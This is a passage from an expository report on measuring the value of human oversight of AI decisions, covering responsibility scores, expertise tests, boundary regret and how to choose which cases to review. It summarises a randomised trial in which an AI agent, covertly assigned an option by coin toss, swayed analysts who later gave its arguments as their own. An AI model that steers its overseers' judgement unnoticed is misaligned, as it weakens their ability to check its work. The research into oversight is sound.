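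The score can also be low when a person has changed a great deal. Someone who reverses every output cuts accuracy to 10% and scores 0, because anyone who knows the AI's output can predict his decision perfectly. A more realistic case is a reviewer who reverses exactly those outputs for which the AI's confidence is below 60%. If the evaluator considers only the outputs, she appears to have some responsibility. The full formula requires the evaluator to include the AI's confidence too, and her score is then 0. That seems right, since a line of code could apply the same rule.

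However, the score does not measure how vigilant a reviewer is. In a month when the AI makes no errors, a careful reviewer and a careless one both score 0 if they approve everything.

The calculation also assumes that the system is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its probabilities don't change over time and can be estimated from a long enough record. This assumption fails when a reviewer is learning or getting tired. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly and checking whether it stabilises. An organisation could leave out a new reviewer's first weeks and restart the calculation whenever the AI changes.

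### What the model predicts

An evaluator with a log can calculate the score directly. Douer and Meyer also wanted to predict it for systems that did not exist yet, so they used signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments distinguish a signal from noise. The theory describes a detector by two numbers. Sensitivity is how well the detector tells signal from noise, and the threshold is how much evidence it needs before it reports a signal. A cautious doctor and a relaxed one may have the same sensitivity but different thresholds.

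Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. They assume that the operator and the machine observe unrelated features of each object. They also assume that the operator knows how accurate the machine is and uses its output perfectly rationally, so she needs less evidence of her own to call an object a target when the machine classifies it as one, and more when it doesn't. They use these assumptions to calculate how often each combination of machine output and human decision occurs, and then the score.

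| Situation | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| AI's sensitivity more than 3 times the human's | Close to 0 |
| AI's sensitivity more than 2 times the human's | Below 20% |
| Both equally sensitive, and both high | 40–60% |
| Both equally sensitive, and both low | 60–80% |
| AI's sensitivity less than a third of the human's | Close to 100% |

The person has more influence on the decision when she and the machine are both poor detectors than when both are good, because a poor machine gives her little reason to depart from her own judgement.

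These figures are for cases where the operator and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of error is. If they disagree, the operator's threshold will differ from the machine's. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility is under 10% when the thresholds are similar, but 40–50% when one is more than ten times the other. Someone who thinks that hitting a civilian is far worse than missing a target has good reason to depart from a machine whose designers weighed those errors differently, even if it is much better than she is at telling civilians from targets. So a person's values can give her a substantial role even when she adds little information.

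The model gives the same score whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it, because in both cases she makes the same choice with the same information. But the model leaves out time pressure, which makes a veto she has to use within seconds worth less than an approval she can withhold indefinitely.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People are not perfectly rational, so the predictions needed testing. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked students to act as quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed the AI's classification. Students gained one point for each correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two points for accepting a defective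 one.

In the first experiment, 60 students worked with both a weak AI, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The experimenters varied how far the lengths overlapped, which made the task hard for half of the students and easier for the rest. In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two strong AIs, one of which had such a low threshold that it flagged almost every defective item but also 65% of the good ones.

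| Student's sensitivity | AI | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% (43% in the second experiment) |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Low | Strong, very low threshold | 73% | 85% |

Across the six groups, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98. This makes the model look more accurate than it was, because two sets of numbers can rise and fall together even when their values are far apart. For students with low sensitivity and a strong AI, measured responsibility was more than three times the prediction, and the second experiment repeated this result.

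Those students overestimated their own ability, and their extra influence made the decisions worse. Their combined sensitivity with the AI was 2.0, while the AI's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light. This situation is also the one that most resembles the oversight of a capable AI. In the model, a rational person would contribute 12%, and an organisation whose reviewers contribute far more than such a figure should check whether they are making the results worse.

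The students also rated their own contribution on a questionnaire. The groups' average ratings correlated closely with their measured responsibility (0.94). But in a statistical analysis, the largest influence on the ratings was how good the AI had seemed, ahead of what the students had actually contributed. This suggests that an AI that merely looked impressive could make people feel less responsible than they were, though the experiments did not test that.

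### Responsibility when something goes wrong

Observers' judgments of a person's contribution may differ considerably from the model's estimate. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a cheese factory in Israel where an alert signals to the operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor sends a false alert for one of the 30 containers. If the operator believes it, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking a container in person takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in delay if the alert was true.

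Operators estimated that, without the alert, they could correctly tell whether a container was empty 90% of the time. Of the alerts that a container is empty, 99.975% are correct. Even when an operator thinks there is still milk inside, the chance that the container is empty is about 99.8%. In that case, the expected cost of trusting the alert is about 11 shekels, compared with nearly 750 for checking. A rational operator therefore always trusts the alert, so the AI's output determines the decision and the operator's responsibility is zero.

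The researchers then told five employees about an accident in which an operator trusted a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the accident had acted properly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the two managers and the production worker took a similar view. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people's answers are only anecdotal, but the pattern resembles the "moral crumple zones" that Passi and Singh describe.

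However, a responsibility score of zero can mean that the evaluator left out an option, and the supervisor pointed to one. In the story, the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the supervisor said the operator could have called to ask. The calculation includes only two choices, trusting the alert or walking to the container. If a call would have settled the matter for less than 11 shekels' worth of time, calling whenever in doubt would have been rational, and the operator's responsibility would not have been zero.

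Strictly speaking, the entropy score does not apply to an accident at all, because entropy describes a pattern over many cases. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. The first compares three sets of probabilities: those that a rational person would reach from all the information, from the AI's information alone, and from her own information alone. The score is

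distance(all, AI's alone) / [distance(all, AI's alone) + distance(all, own alone)]

where the distance is a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose a disease was as likely as not to begin with. The AI's evidence alone would make it 90% likely, and the doctor's evidence alone would make it 30% likely. If the two are independent, together they make it about 79% likely. That is much closer to the AI's figure, so the doctor's score is about 0.23.

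The second measure is how reasonable the doctor's action was, given that information. It equals 1 if she chose the option with the highest expected payoff and falls towards 0 as her choice gets worse. An investigator can rarely establish what the doctor actually thought, so both measures are based on what a rational person would have believed. She could therefore score 0.23 without having looked at her own evidence.

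### Measuring a person's share of a text

Overseers increasingly work on documents, which have no yes-or-no answer to override. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, developed a similar measure for text that an AI writes from a person's instructions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and the less probable a text is, the more information it contains. This quantity, the text's self-information, is the negative logarithm of its probability. The researchers calculate it once without the person's input and once with it. The difference is the information that the input and the output share, their mutual information, and

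human contribution = mutual information of input and output / self-information of output

If a report contains 1,000 bits of information for a model without the person's instructions and 700 bits for a model with them, the person contributed 30%. This measure attributes to the person only the information that their input explains, whereas the responsibility score attributes to them everything that the AI's variables don't explain. Random variation therefore lowers the human share of a text under this measure but raises the human share of a decision under the responsibility score.

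Xie and colleagues tested the measure on abstracts, news articles, patents and poems. As expected, scores were highest when the AI polished a complete human text and fell as the input shrank to a summary, a title or a subject. In two real conversations with ChatGPT, the human contribution was 92.86% for an editing request and 16.14% for a creative writing request. People comparing pairs of texts agreed with the measure's ranking 95.93% of the time. However, the researchers had left out pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, which would have been the hardest to judge.

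The measure's main weakness for assessing oversight is that it covers only what the person contributes before the AI writes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that editing, selecting and compiling AI output may also be significant creative work. If an editor reads ten drafts, rejects nine for factual errors and publishes the tenth, none of that oversight counts towards the score. A long prompt full of false claims would still score highly.

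### Whether people can report their own influence

Asking reviewers how much they contributed is much simpler than any of these calculations. The students inspecting rectangles estimated their contribution fairly accurately on average, but they learned after every item whether they had been right. Professionals often get no such feedback, and some of their decisions have no single right answer.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of such decisions. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, and recommended whether to extend or discontinue a policy. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, before making the recommendation. At each point, a coin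 toss that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

They chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance would have produced 50%. Because a coin toss determined which option the agent preferred, the agent must have caused the gap. The design measures the AI's influence without needing a right answer or asking anyone to record a judgement first. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the analytical decisions fed into the recommendation, and the agent's randomly assigned preferences on those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

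Afterwards, most analysts accurately recalled what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The analysts may still have known that the agent influenced them. The researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and an analyst who finds an argument convincing can reasonably give it as her own reason. It also wasn't wrong to follow the agent, since both options were defensible. But someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that the analysts' own judgement had settled the questions, when a coin toss had largely determined the answers. An organisation that wants to know how much its reviewers influence decisions should therefore record their judgements before they see the AI's output,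 or vary the output at random where that is safe, and use interviews as a supplement.

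## Testing whether the reviewer knows something that would improve the decision

A reviewer can be less accurate than an AI and still know something useful that the AI does not. Suppose the price of a house depends on its floor area and the state of its roof, but the AI has data only on the floor area. An estate agent who has visited the house knows that the roof leaks, but the AI may still give better estimates because it makes better use of the floor area.

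*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) simulates a similar situation. Each outcome was the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded quantity and random noise. An algorithm saw only the recorded quantity and predicted the outcome from it as accurately as possible. An expert saw both quantities but registered only whether each was positive or negative, and was somewhat erratic. The algorithm's average squared error was 1.33. The expert's was 2.67, or 1.92 when the expert's predictions were rescaled to minimise the error. Someone who compared only their accuracy would have replaced the expert and lost the only source of information about the unrecorded quantity.

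### The expertise test

An evaluator can test for this kind of knowledge without knowing what it consists of. Alur and colleagues start by assuming that the expert knows nothing beyond what is on record. If so, then among cases with identical records, the expert's judgement should have no connection with the truth. This is the null hypothesis:

Y ⊥ J | X

Y is the true state, J is the expert's judgement and X is the set of recorded features that an algorithm could use. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given". An algorithm that uses only X cannot distinguish between two patients with the same X, so a doctor who can tell which is sicker must be using information that isn't in X.

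The test has five steps.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's judgements on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement meant for the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that contain fewer errors than the real one, settling ties at random.

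That share is effectively the p-value, the chance that an expert with no extra information would have done this well. If it is very small, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the expert knows something that X leaves out.

With yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the number of errors only if both the judgements and the outcomes differ. Suppose a doctor admits one patient and sends home another with an identical record, and only one of them turns out to need hospital care. Swapping her decisions creates two errors if she admitted the right patient and removes two if she admitted the wrong one. The test therefore checks whether doctors choose correctly within such pairs more often than chance.

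X can also be the AI's output, in which case the test shows whether the reviewer adds anything to that particular AI. An organisation that never recorded J can use the final decisions instead, because if the AI gives both cases in a pair the same output, any difference between the two decisions must come from the reviewer.

### Emergency-room decisions about bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted patients as needing hospital care if they had an urgent procedure to stop the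 bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients needing care who got admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple rule based on the score was more accurate than the physicians, who admitted nearly everyone to avoid missing a dangerous bleed. But the physicians did well on the expertise test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, 44 pairs differed in both decision and outcome. The physicians admitted the right patient in 42 of these pairs and the wrong one in 2. The p-value was below 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can produce.

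This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something the score leaves out, but not that they knew a great deal. The other 956 pairs contributed nothing to the result. The missing information may also have been ordinary. For example, the score does not include blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely. A newer AI that reads a patient's whole file could take account of any drugs recorded there, so the physicians' advantage over it might be smaller or absent.

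The score also sorts measurements such as haemoglobin into bands, while physicians see the exact values, so Alur and colleagues repeated the test with those values. No two patients matched perfectly, but in the 1,000 closest pairs the physicians chose correctly 36 times and wrongly 6 times.

Even if physicians add something on average, a hospital still needs to know when to ask them. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 patients into groups with identical inputs, but most of the 669 groups were too small to analyse. They instead formed larger groups in which no algorithm of a chosen type could predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. When they chose small decision trees, this produced seven groups.

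Within each group, the method measures the covariance between the physicians' decisions and the outcomes, which is a measure of how far the two move together. If it is zero, the method ignores the physician. Otherwise it uses the physician's view to adjust the prediction, which lowers the average squared error by at least

4 × Cov(Y, J)²

compared with any algorithm of the chosen type, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. A covariance of 0.1, for example, guarantees an improvement of 0.04. The physicians' decisions did contain information that no small decision tree could extract from the nine inputs and the score.

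### What invalidates the test

Poor matching is the most obvious danger. If the patients in a pair have different records, a doctor may use the recorded difference to tell them apart, without any private knowledge. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases in which the expert knew nothing extra. When they forced every case into a pair, however poor the match, the test wrongly detected expertise every time. Good matches are harder to find when there are more recorded features, so the method suits a nine-item score much better than an AI that reads scans or long documents.

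Small samples cause the opposite error, where the test misses real expertise. In simulations where the records were useless for predicting the outcome, a test with 200 cases reliably detected experts only if they were right at least 75% of the time. With 1,200 cases, it reliably detected experts who were right about 60% of the time. So a small organisation can't conclude from a failed test that its reviewers know nothing useful.

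The test also requires the outcome of every case. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, an example of the selective labels problem. The bleeding study has a milder version of this problem. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure that a patient at home can't, so admissions may look better judged than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency physician, decides on the procedure, and that they could see which patients came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If two patients have the same slight bleed, and a specialist treats the one in hospital as a precaution while the other recovers at home, the admission and the discharge both count as correct.

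Decisions that change the outcome are harder to deal with. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied college advisers at Georgia State University who worked with software that flags students at risk. In one example, based on a real case, an adviser learns that a student's medical condition rules out long walks, and helps the student choose classes in nearby buildings. For an action like this to count as expert, Schechtman and colleagues require three things:

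- it helped the student;
- the adviser chose it because of information that the software lacked;
- it helped this student more than it would have helped someone without that circumstance.

They prove that records of actions and outcomes alone are not enough to establish all three. If students who received a certain kind of advice later got better grades, the advice may work for everyone, or the advisers may have given it to students who were going to do well anyway. A negative link is also ambiguous, since advisers may give the most help to students already in trouble.

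For decisions of this kind, the expertise test can only rule things out. A type of advice that has no statistical link with later results among students with similar records almost certainly doesn't meet the definition, while one that has a link might. Five of the 20 types of intervention the advisers could choose from passed the test. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three interventions were "plausibly" expert. The advisers' written notes support this because they refer to students' finances, career goals and personal circumstances, information the software did not have.

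### Putting a value on what the reviewer knows

The expertise test shows whether a reviewer knows something extra, but not how much that knowledge could improve decisions. The group that developed the reliance measures in the first section has also proposed measures of the value of information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an early version of these measures, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops them further.

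They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each true state, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. R(A) is this person's average payoff when they see only the AI's output, and R(A, J) is their average payoff when they see the reviewer's judgement too. Then

value of the reviewer's judgement = R(A, J) − R(A)

Exchanging the roles gives R(A, J) − R(J), which is the value of the AI's output to someone who already has the human's judgement.

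In the running example, the reviewer objects to 40 of the AI's 100 wrong outputs and 27 of its 900 right ones. If her objections are equally reliable for "yes" and "no" outputs and all errors are equally serious, the ideal decision-maker reverses the AI's answer whenever she objects, because the AI is wrong in 40 of those 67 cases. Her objections are therefore worth (40 − 27)/1,000, or 0.013 per case, the same as her net contribution.

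The two figures can differ because an ideal decision-maker ignores unhelpful advice. With the AI that is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer's net contribution is negative. The ideal decision-maker would keep every AI output despite the reviewer's objections, so the value of those objections is zero.

A reviewer's judgement can also be worthless by itself but very valuable when combined with the AI's output. For example, a reviewer might have no idea whether a transaction is fraudulent but be able to see that the AI has read the wrong account. On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who sees the AI's answer and knows it is wrong also knows the right answer. A test of how well the reviewer answers unaided would miss this ability.

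Guo and colleagues also define the value of a single signal, such as a temperature of 21°C for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. It is the average payoff with the signal minus the average payoff without it, over the cases where the signal occurs. In the running example, each of the reviewer's objections is worth (40 − 27)/67, or about 0.19 of a correct decision. Her silence is worth nothing, because the ideal decision-maker would have kept the AI's answer anyway.

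To estimate these values, an evaluator trains two statistical models on past cases with known outcomes, one using the AI's output and the other using that output plus the reviewer's judgement. The evaluator then compares the payoffs from the two models' best choices on cases not used to train either model. The result depends partly on the type of model. In one check on chest X-rays, three standard methods gave values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the available information.

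Guo and colleagues used this approach to compare five AI models with radiologists' written reports in identifying patients with a heart problem. Blood tests established which patients had one. The reports contained information about the diagnosis that was missing from each model's predictions, and vice versa. An organisation would hope for this result before asking radiologists to oversee such a system, but it does not show that they would improve its decisions in practice.

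### Does the measure predict which AI helps people more?

Guo and colleagues tested the measure in an experiment with 421 people, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. They built two AIs with almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that participants could see but not interpret, because the researchers had disguised their names and values. The other used only features that participants understood. By the researchers' calculation, information from the AI with the disguised features could reduce error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other AI.

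| What people saw with the AI's estimate | Fall in error, AI with disguised features | Fall in error, AI without them |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| How much each feature moved the estimate | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| The same, with features that added new information highlighted | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

Across all three conditions, the AI with the higher information value reduced people's errors by 6.24 points and the other AI reduced them by 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). The first AI was clearly better only when the display highlighted where its estimate contained information that people lacked. The experiment supports using such highlights, but it does not show that an AI with a higher information value helps people more without them.

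Guo and colleagues also report that information value predicted improvement across four tasks in an older dataset, but the match was loose. The AI's advice had the highest information value in a task about art, where people improved most. It had the lowest in a task about cities, yet people improved more than twice as much there as in a task about census data.

### Knowledge that would not change the decision

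A reviewer's objections can be informative without improving the decision. When the reviewer of the 98% accurate AI objects, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 2% to about 21%, and with enough cases the expertise test would detect this. But the AI is still right about 79% of the time when she objects, so if all errors are equally serious, the best choice is to keep the AI's decision.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, used this point to object to expertise tests. They argue that these tests measure whether the human knows more than the AI, but an organisation needs to know whether that knowledge would change what it does.

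In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, the AI gives each a 30% chance of disease, and 30 have it. A human reader is right 80% of the time, whether or not the disease is present, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She says "disease" for 24 of the 30 patients who have it and 14 of the 70 who don't. She says "no disease" for the other 6 who have it and the other 56 who don't.

After she says "disease", the probability is therefore 24/38, or 63%. After she says "no disease", it is 6/62, or about 10%. Whether either answer matters depends on the payoffs. In the table below, errors earn nothing, and a correct answer earns one point unless the table lists a different value.

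| Payoffs | Choose "disease" if its probability is above | Choice from the AI's 30% alone | Does the reader change it? | Value of her view, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers earn 1 | 1/2 | No disease | Yes, by saying "disease" | (24 − 14)/100 = 0.10 |
| A correct "disease" earns 5 | 1/6 | Disease | Yes, by saying "no disease" | (56 − 6 × 5)/100 = 0.26 |
| A correct "no disease" earns 5 | 5/6 | No disease | No | 0 |

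The reader has the same information in all three rows. With equal payoffs, her answer of "disease" raises the probability of disease from 30% to 63%, which is above the 50% threshold. When a correct "no disease" earns five points, the threshold is 83%, and no answer she gives can raise the probability that far. Switching the decision to "disease" whenever she reports it would gain 24 points and lose 70.

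### Boundary regret

Shah and colleagues call the missing quantity "boundary regret". It is what an organisation loses by sticking to the AI's choice after hearing the reviewer:

boundary regret = payoff of the best action − payoff of the AI's action

The evaluator calculates both payoffs using the updated probability. With equal payoffs, if the reader says "disease", the expected payoff is 0.63 for choosing "disease" and 0.37 for keeping "no disease", so the boundary regret is 0.26. If she says "no disease", the AI's choice is still best and the regret is zero. She says "disease" for 38% of such patients, so the expected boundary regret is 0.38 × 0.26, or 0.10, which equals the value of her view in the table.

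The average boundary regret always equals the value of information. The reader's answer will move the probability to 63% or 10%, but these average to the original 30% when weighted by how often she gives each answer. Because the expected payoff of any fixed action is linear in the probability, keeping the AI's action whatever she says has the same expected payoff as never asking her. The value of asking her is therefore the average payoff from taking the best action after each answer, minus the average payoff from keeping the AI's action. For each answer, the difference between these payoffs is the boundary regret, and averaging it over the answers gives the value of information.

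A review therefore has value only if at least one possible answer would move the probability across a threshold. Shah and colleagues verified the proofs with Lean, a computer proof checker. They acknowledge that the equality is a form of a classical result in decision theory, and they add a way to apply it to individual cases and reviewers.

The objection applies to the expertise test, which does not use payoffs, but not to Guo and colleagues' measure in general. If A is the AI's probability and the payoffs are those of real actions, R(A, J) − R(A) is the expected boundary regret averaged over all cases. The objection does apply to their measure when the evaluator scores the probabilities themselves, as Guo and colleagues did for the X-rays, because any improvement in a probability then counts as valuable even if it would not change what anyone does.

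Organisations often disagree about payoffs. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether one source of information is worth more than another at every possible threshold. If it is, it is the better source whatever the payoffs. One of their five X-ray models passed this check against the other four. If a reviewer's view is valuable at some thresholds and worthless at others, the organisation has to decide which errors it cares about most.

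### The chest X-ray study

Shah and colleagues tested their argument on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had examined for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. This gave 25 reader–task pairs, each of one radiologist and one condition. For each pair, they treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. They estimated how an AI model's probability should change after each radiologist's answer, and calculated the boundary regret under the three payoff schemes in the table above.

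For each pair, they also calculated the correlation between how much the radiologist's answer improved the AI's prediction and how much boundary regret it produced.

| Payoffs | Average correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation | Cases of strongest disagreement with no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers earn 1 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| A correct "disease" earns 5 | −0.051 | 15 of 25 | 28.3% |
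| A correct "no disease" earns 5 | −0.112 | 0 of 7 | 97.4% |

The last column covers the tenth of cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed most. A reviewer might naturally want to discuss these first. When a correct "no disease" earned five points, 97.4% of these cases had no estimated value, because even a radiologist's firm "disease" rarely raised the probability above 83%.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The figure of −0.112 comes from only seven pairs, since the other 18 had no boundary regret. When Shah and colleagues extended the analysis to six AI models and eight radiologists, which made 240 pairs, the middle correlation changed from −0.051 to +0.196. The other two were +0.470 and −0.056. In both analyses, useful predictions and useful decisions go together much more closely under some payoffs than under others.

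The scheme that produced the 97.4% is also extreme. Shah and colleagues included it as a test in which they expected reviews to have almost no value. A hospital that considers a missed disease worse than a false alarm would be closer to the scheme in which a correct "disease" earns five points. Under that scheme, most strong disagreements did have value.

Because the study treats other radiologists' opinions as the truth, a radiologist who notices something her colleagues miss gets no credit for it and may even appear to be wrong. The study therefore measures knowledge that radiologists share and the AI lacks, and would overlook rare individual skill.

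Boundary regret is also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. Shah and colleagues ran simulations in which they distorted the odds by a factor of about 2.7. In some set-ups the distortion made no difference, but in others it produced positive boundary regret in between 23% and 51% of the cases that otherwise had none. An evaluator should first check that, for example, events the system gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

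### Choosing which cases to review

If reviewers have time for only one case in ten, an organisation has to choose the cases before it knows what the reviewers will say. Shah and colleagues calculate the expected boundary regret of each case by predicting the likely answers and what each would change. For the patient with a 30% chance of disease, the expected boundary regret would be 0.10, 0.26 or 0, depending on the payoffs.

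They compared this ranking with several others on the original 25 pairs. The table shows the gain in average payoff across all cases from reviewing 10% of them.

| How the system chose cases | All correct answers earn 1 | A correct "disease" earns 5 | A correct "no disease" earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Closeness of the AI's probability to the threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
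| The AI's uncertainty | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| How much the reader would improve the prediction | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

With equal payoffs, ranking by expected boundary regret beat ranking by closeness to the threshold in 24 of the 25 pairs and tied in the other. With a correct "disease" worth five points, it did better in three pairs and tied in 22. Choosing the cases where the reader was likely to be most informative was only slightly better than choosing at random, which supports the objection to relying on expertise alone.

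Closeness to the threshold did nearly as well as boundary regret and is much simpler to calculate. It requires the AI's probabilities and a decision about payoffs, but no data on how reviewers tend to answer. An organisation without a long record of its reviewers' judgements could reasonably start with this measure.

Using the right payoffs matters more than the choice between these two methods. Shah and colleagues also ranked cases as if every correct answer earned one point, although a correct "disease" earned five. With a budget of 10%, the system selected none of the cases it should have, and the average payoff was 0.84 instead of 0.87. With a budget of 20%, the average payoff was 0.89 instead of 0.96.

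The ranking should also account for the cost of review. If a reader's view is worth a tenth of a correct diagnosis, a review that costs more than that isn't worth doing, however uncertain the AI is. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models' answers, and recommends ranking them by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could correct them, how much harm they would do and how much the review would cost. On its benchmark, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure at a 20% budget, and did better on another measure at every budget. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

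A reviewer doesn't have to examine a whole case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects and gives a rule for choosing which to send to a human. The rule favours aspects that matter for the final verdict and on which the human's opinion is hard to predict from the AI's. In data from up to 3,408 submissions to a machine-learning conference, human views on three aspects chosen this way gave predictions as good as human views on all ten. The researchers extracted those views from existing reviews, so they did not test whether reviewers who looked at only three aspects would judge them equally well.

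Organisations also use human checks to estimate quantities, such as the average satisfaction of customers whose comments an AI has classified. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns which tasks most need human labels as the labels come in. It matched the accuracy of an equal split between tasks with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one test and 4.5% fewer in another. These labels are useful because they make the estimate more precise, even if they change no individual decision.

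### Potential value and realised value

All of these measures give the value a reviewer's knowledge would have if it were used perfectly. In the X-ray study, a statistical formula combined each radiologist's answer with the AI's probability and selected the action, so no radiologist had to decide how far to trust the AI. A hospital would get the same gains only if radiologists reported their views accurately, someone combined those views correctly with the AI's output, and the hospital acted on the result.

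The gap can be large even when the reviewer makes a positive contribution. Suppose the reviewer in the running example had recorded her judgements before seeing the AI's outputs, and had disagreed with 70 of the 100 wrong outputs and 40 of the 900 right ones. Following her judgement every time would have produced 30 more correct decisions than the AI alone, so her knowledge had a potential value of 0.030 per case. Her actual reversals produced only 13 more correct decisions, less than half of that potential.

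Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%. People failed to use information the AI had given them, and knowing more themselves would not necessarily have helped.

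An organisation that measures both values can avoid some serious mistakes when it tries to improve oversight. If the potential value is close to zero, encouraging reviewers to override the AI more often will only add errors. They would first need information that could change a decision, as the benefits officer needed the payslip. If the potential value is high and the realised value is low, the reviewers already have the information, and the organisation has to find out why it isn't affecting the final decision.

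## Measuring how well reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer who catches 40% of an AI's errors may be bad at recognising them, or she may suspect many more but reject an output only when she is nearly certain it is wrong. The catch rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Better information would help in the first, while in the second she may only need to object more often.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to measure two things separately: how well a reviewer can tell AI errors from correct outputs, and how readily the reviewer flags an output as wrong. The "signal" is an error by the AI, and the reviewer is the detector. Douer and Meyer applied the same theory to an operator looking for targets.

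### Skill and readiness to reject

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some look fine and some correct outputs look odd, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects an output if it looks wrong enough to pass her threshold, called the criterion. Her skill, or sensitivity, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d prime").

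An evaluator can calculate both from the catch rate, c, and the false rejection rate, f:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [z(c) + z(f)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is about −0.25 and z(3%) is about −1.88. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, so her rejections contain no information about which outputs are wrong. A criterion of 0 means she is as likely to miss an error as to reject a correct output, and a higher criterion means she is more reluctant to reject.

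The reviewer in the running example catches 40% of errors and rejects 3% of correct outputs. Her d′ is −0.25 + 1.88, or about 1.63, and her criterion is about 1.07. The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 decisions if she kept the same skill but changed her criterion.

| Criterion | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
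| 0.50 | 62% | 9.4% | 62 | 85 | −23 |
| 1.07 (her actual criterion) | 40% | 3.0% | 40 | 27 | +13 |
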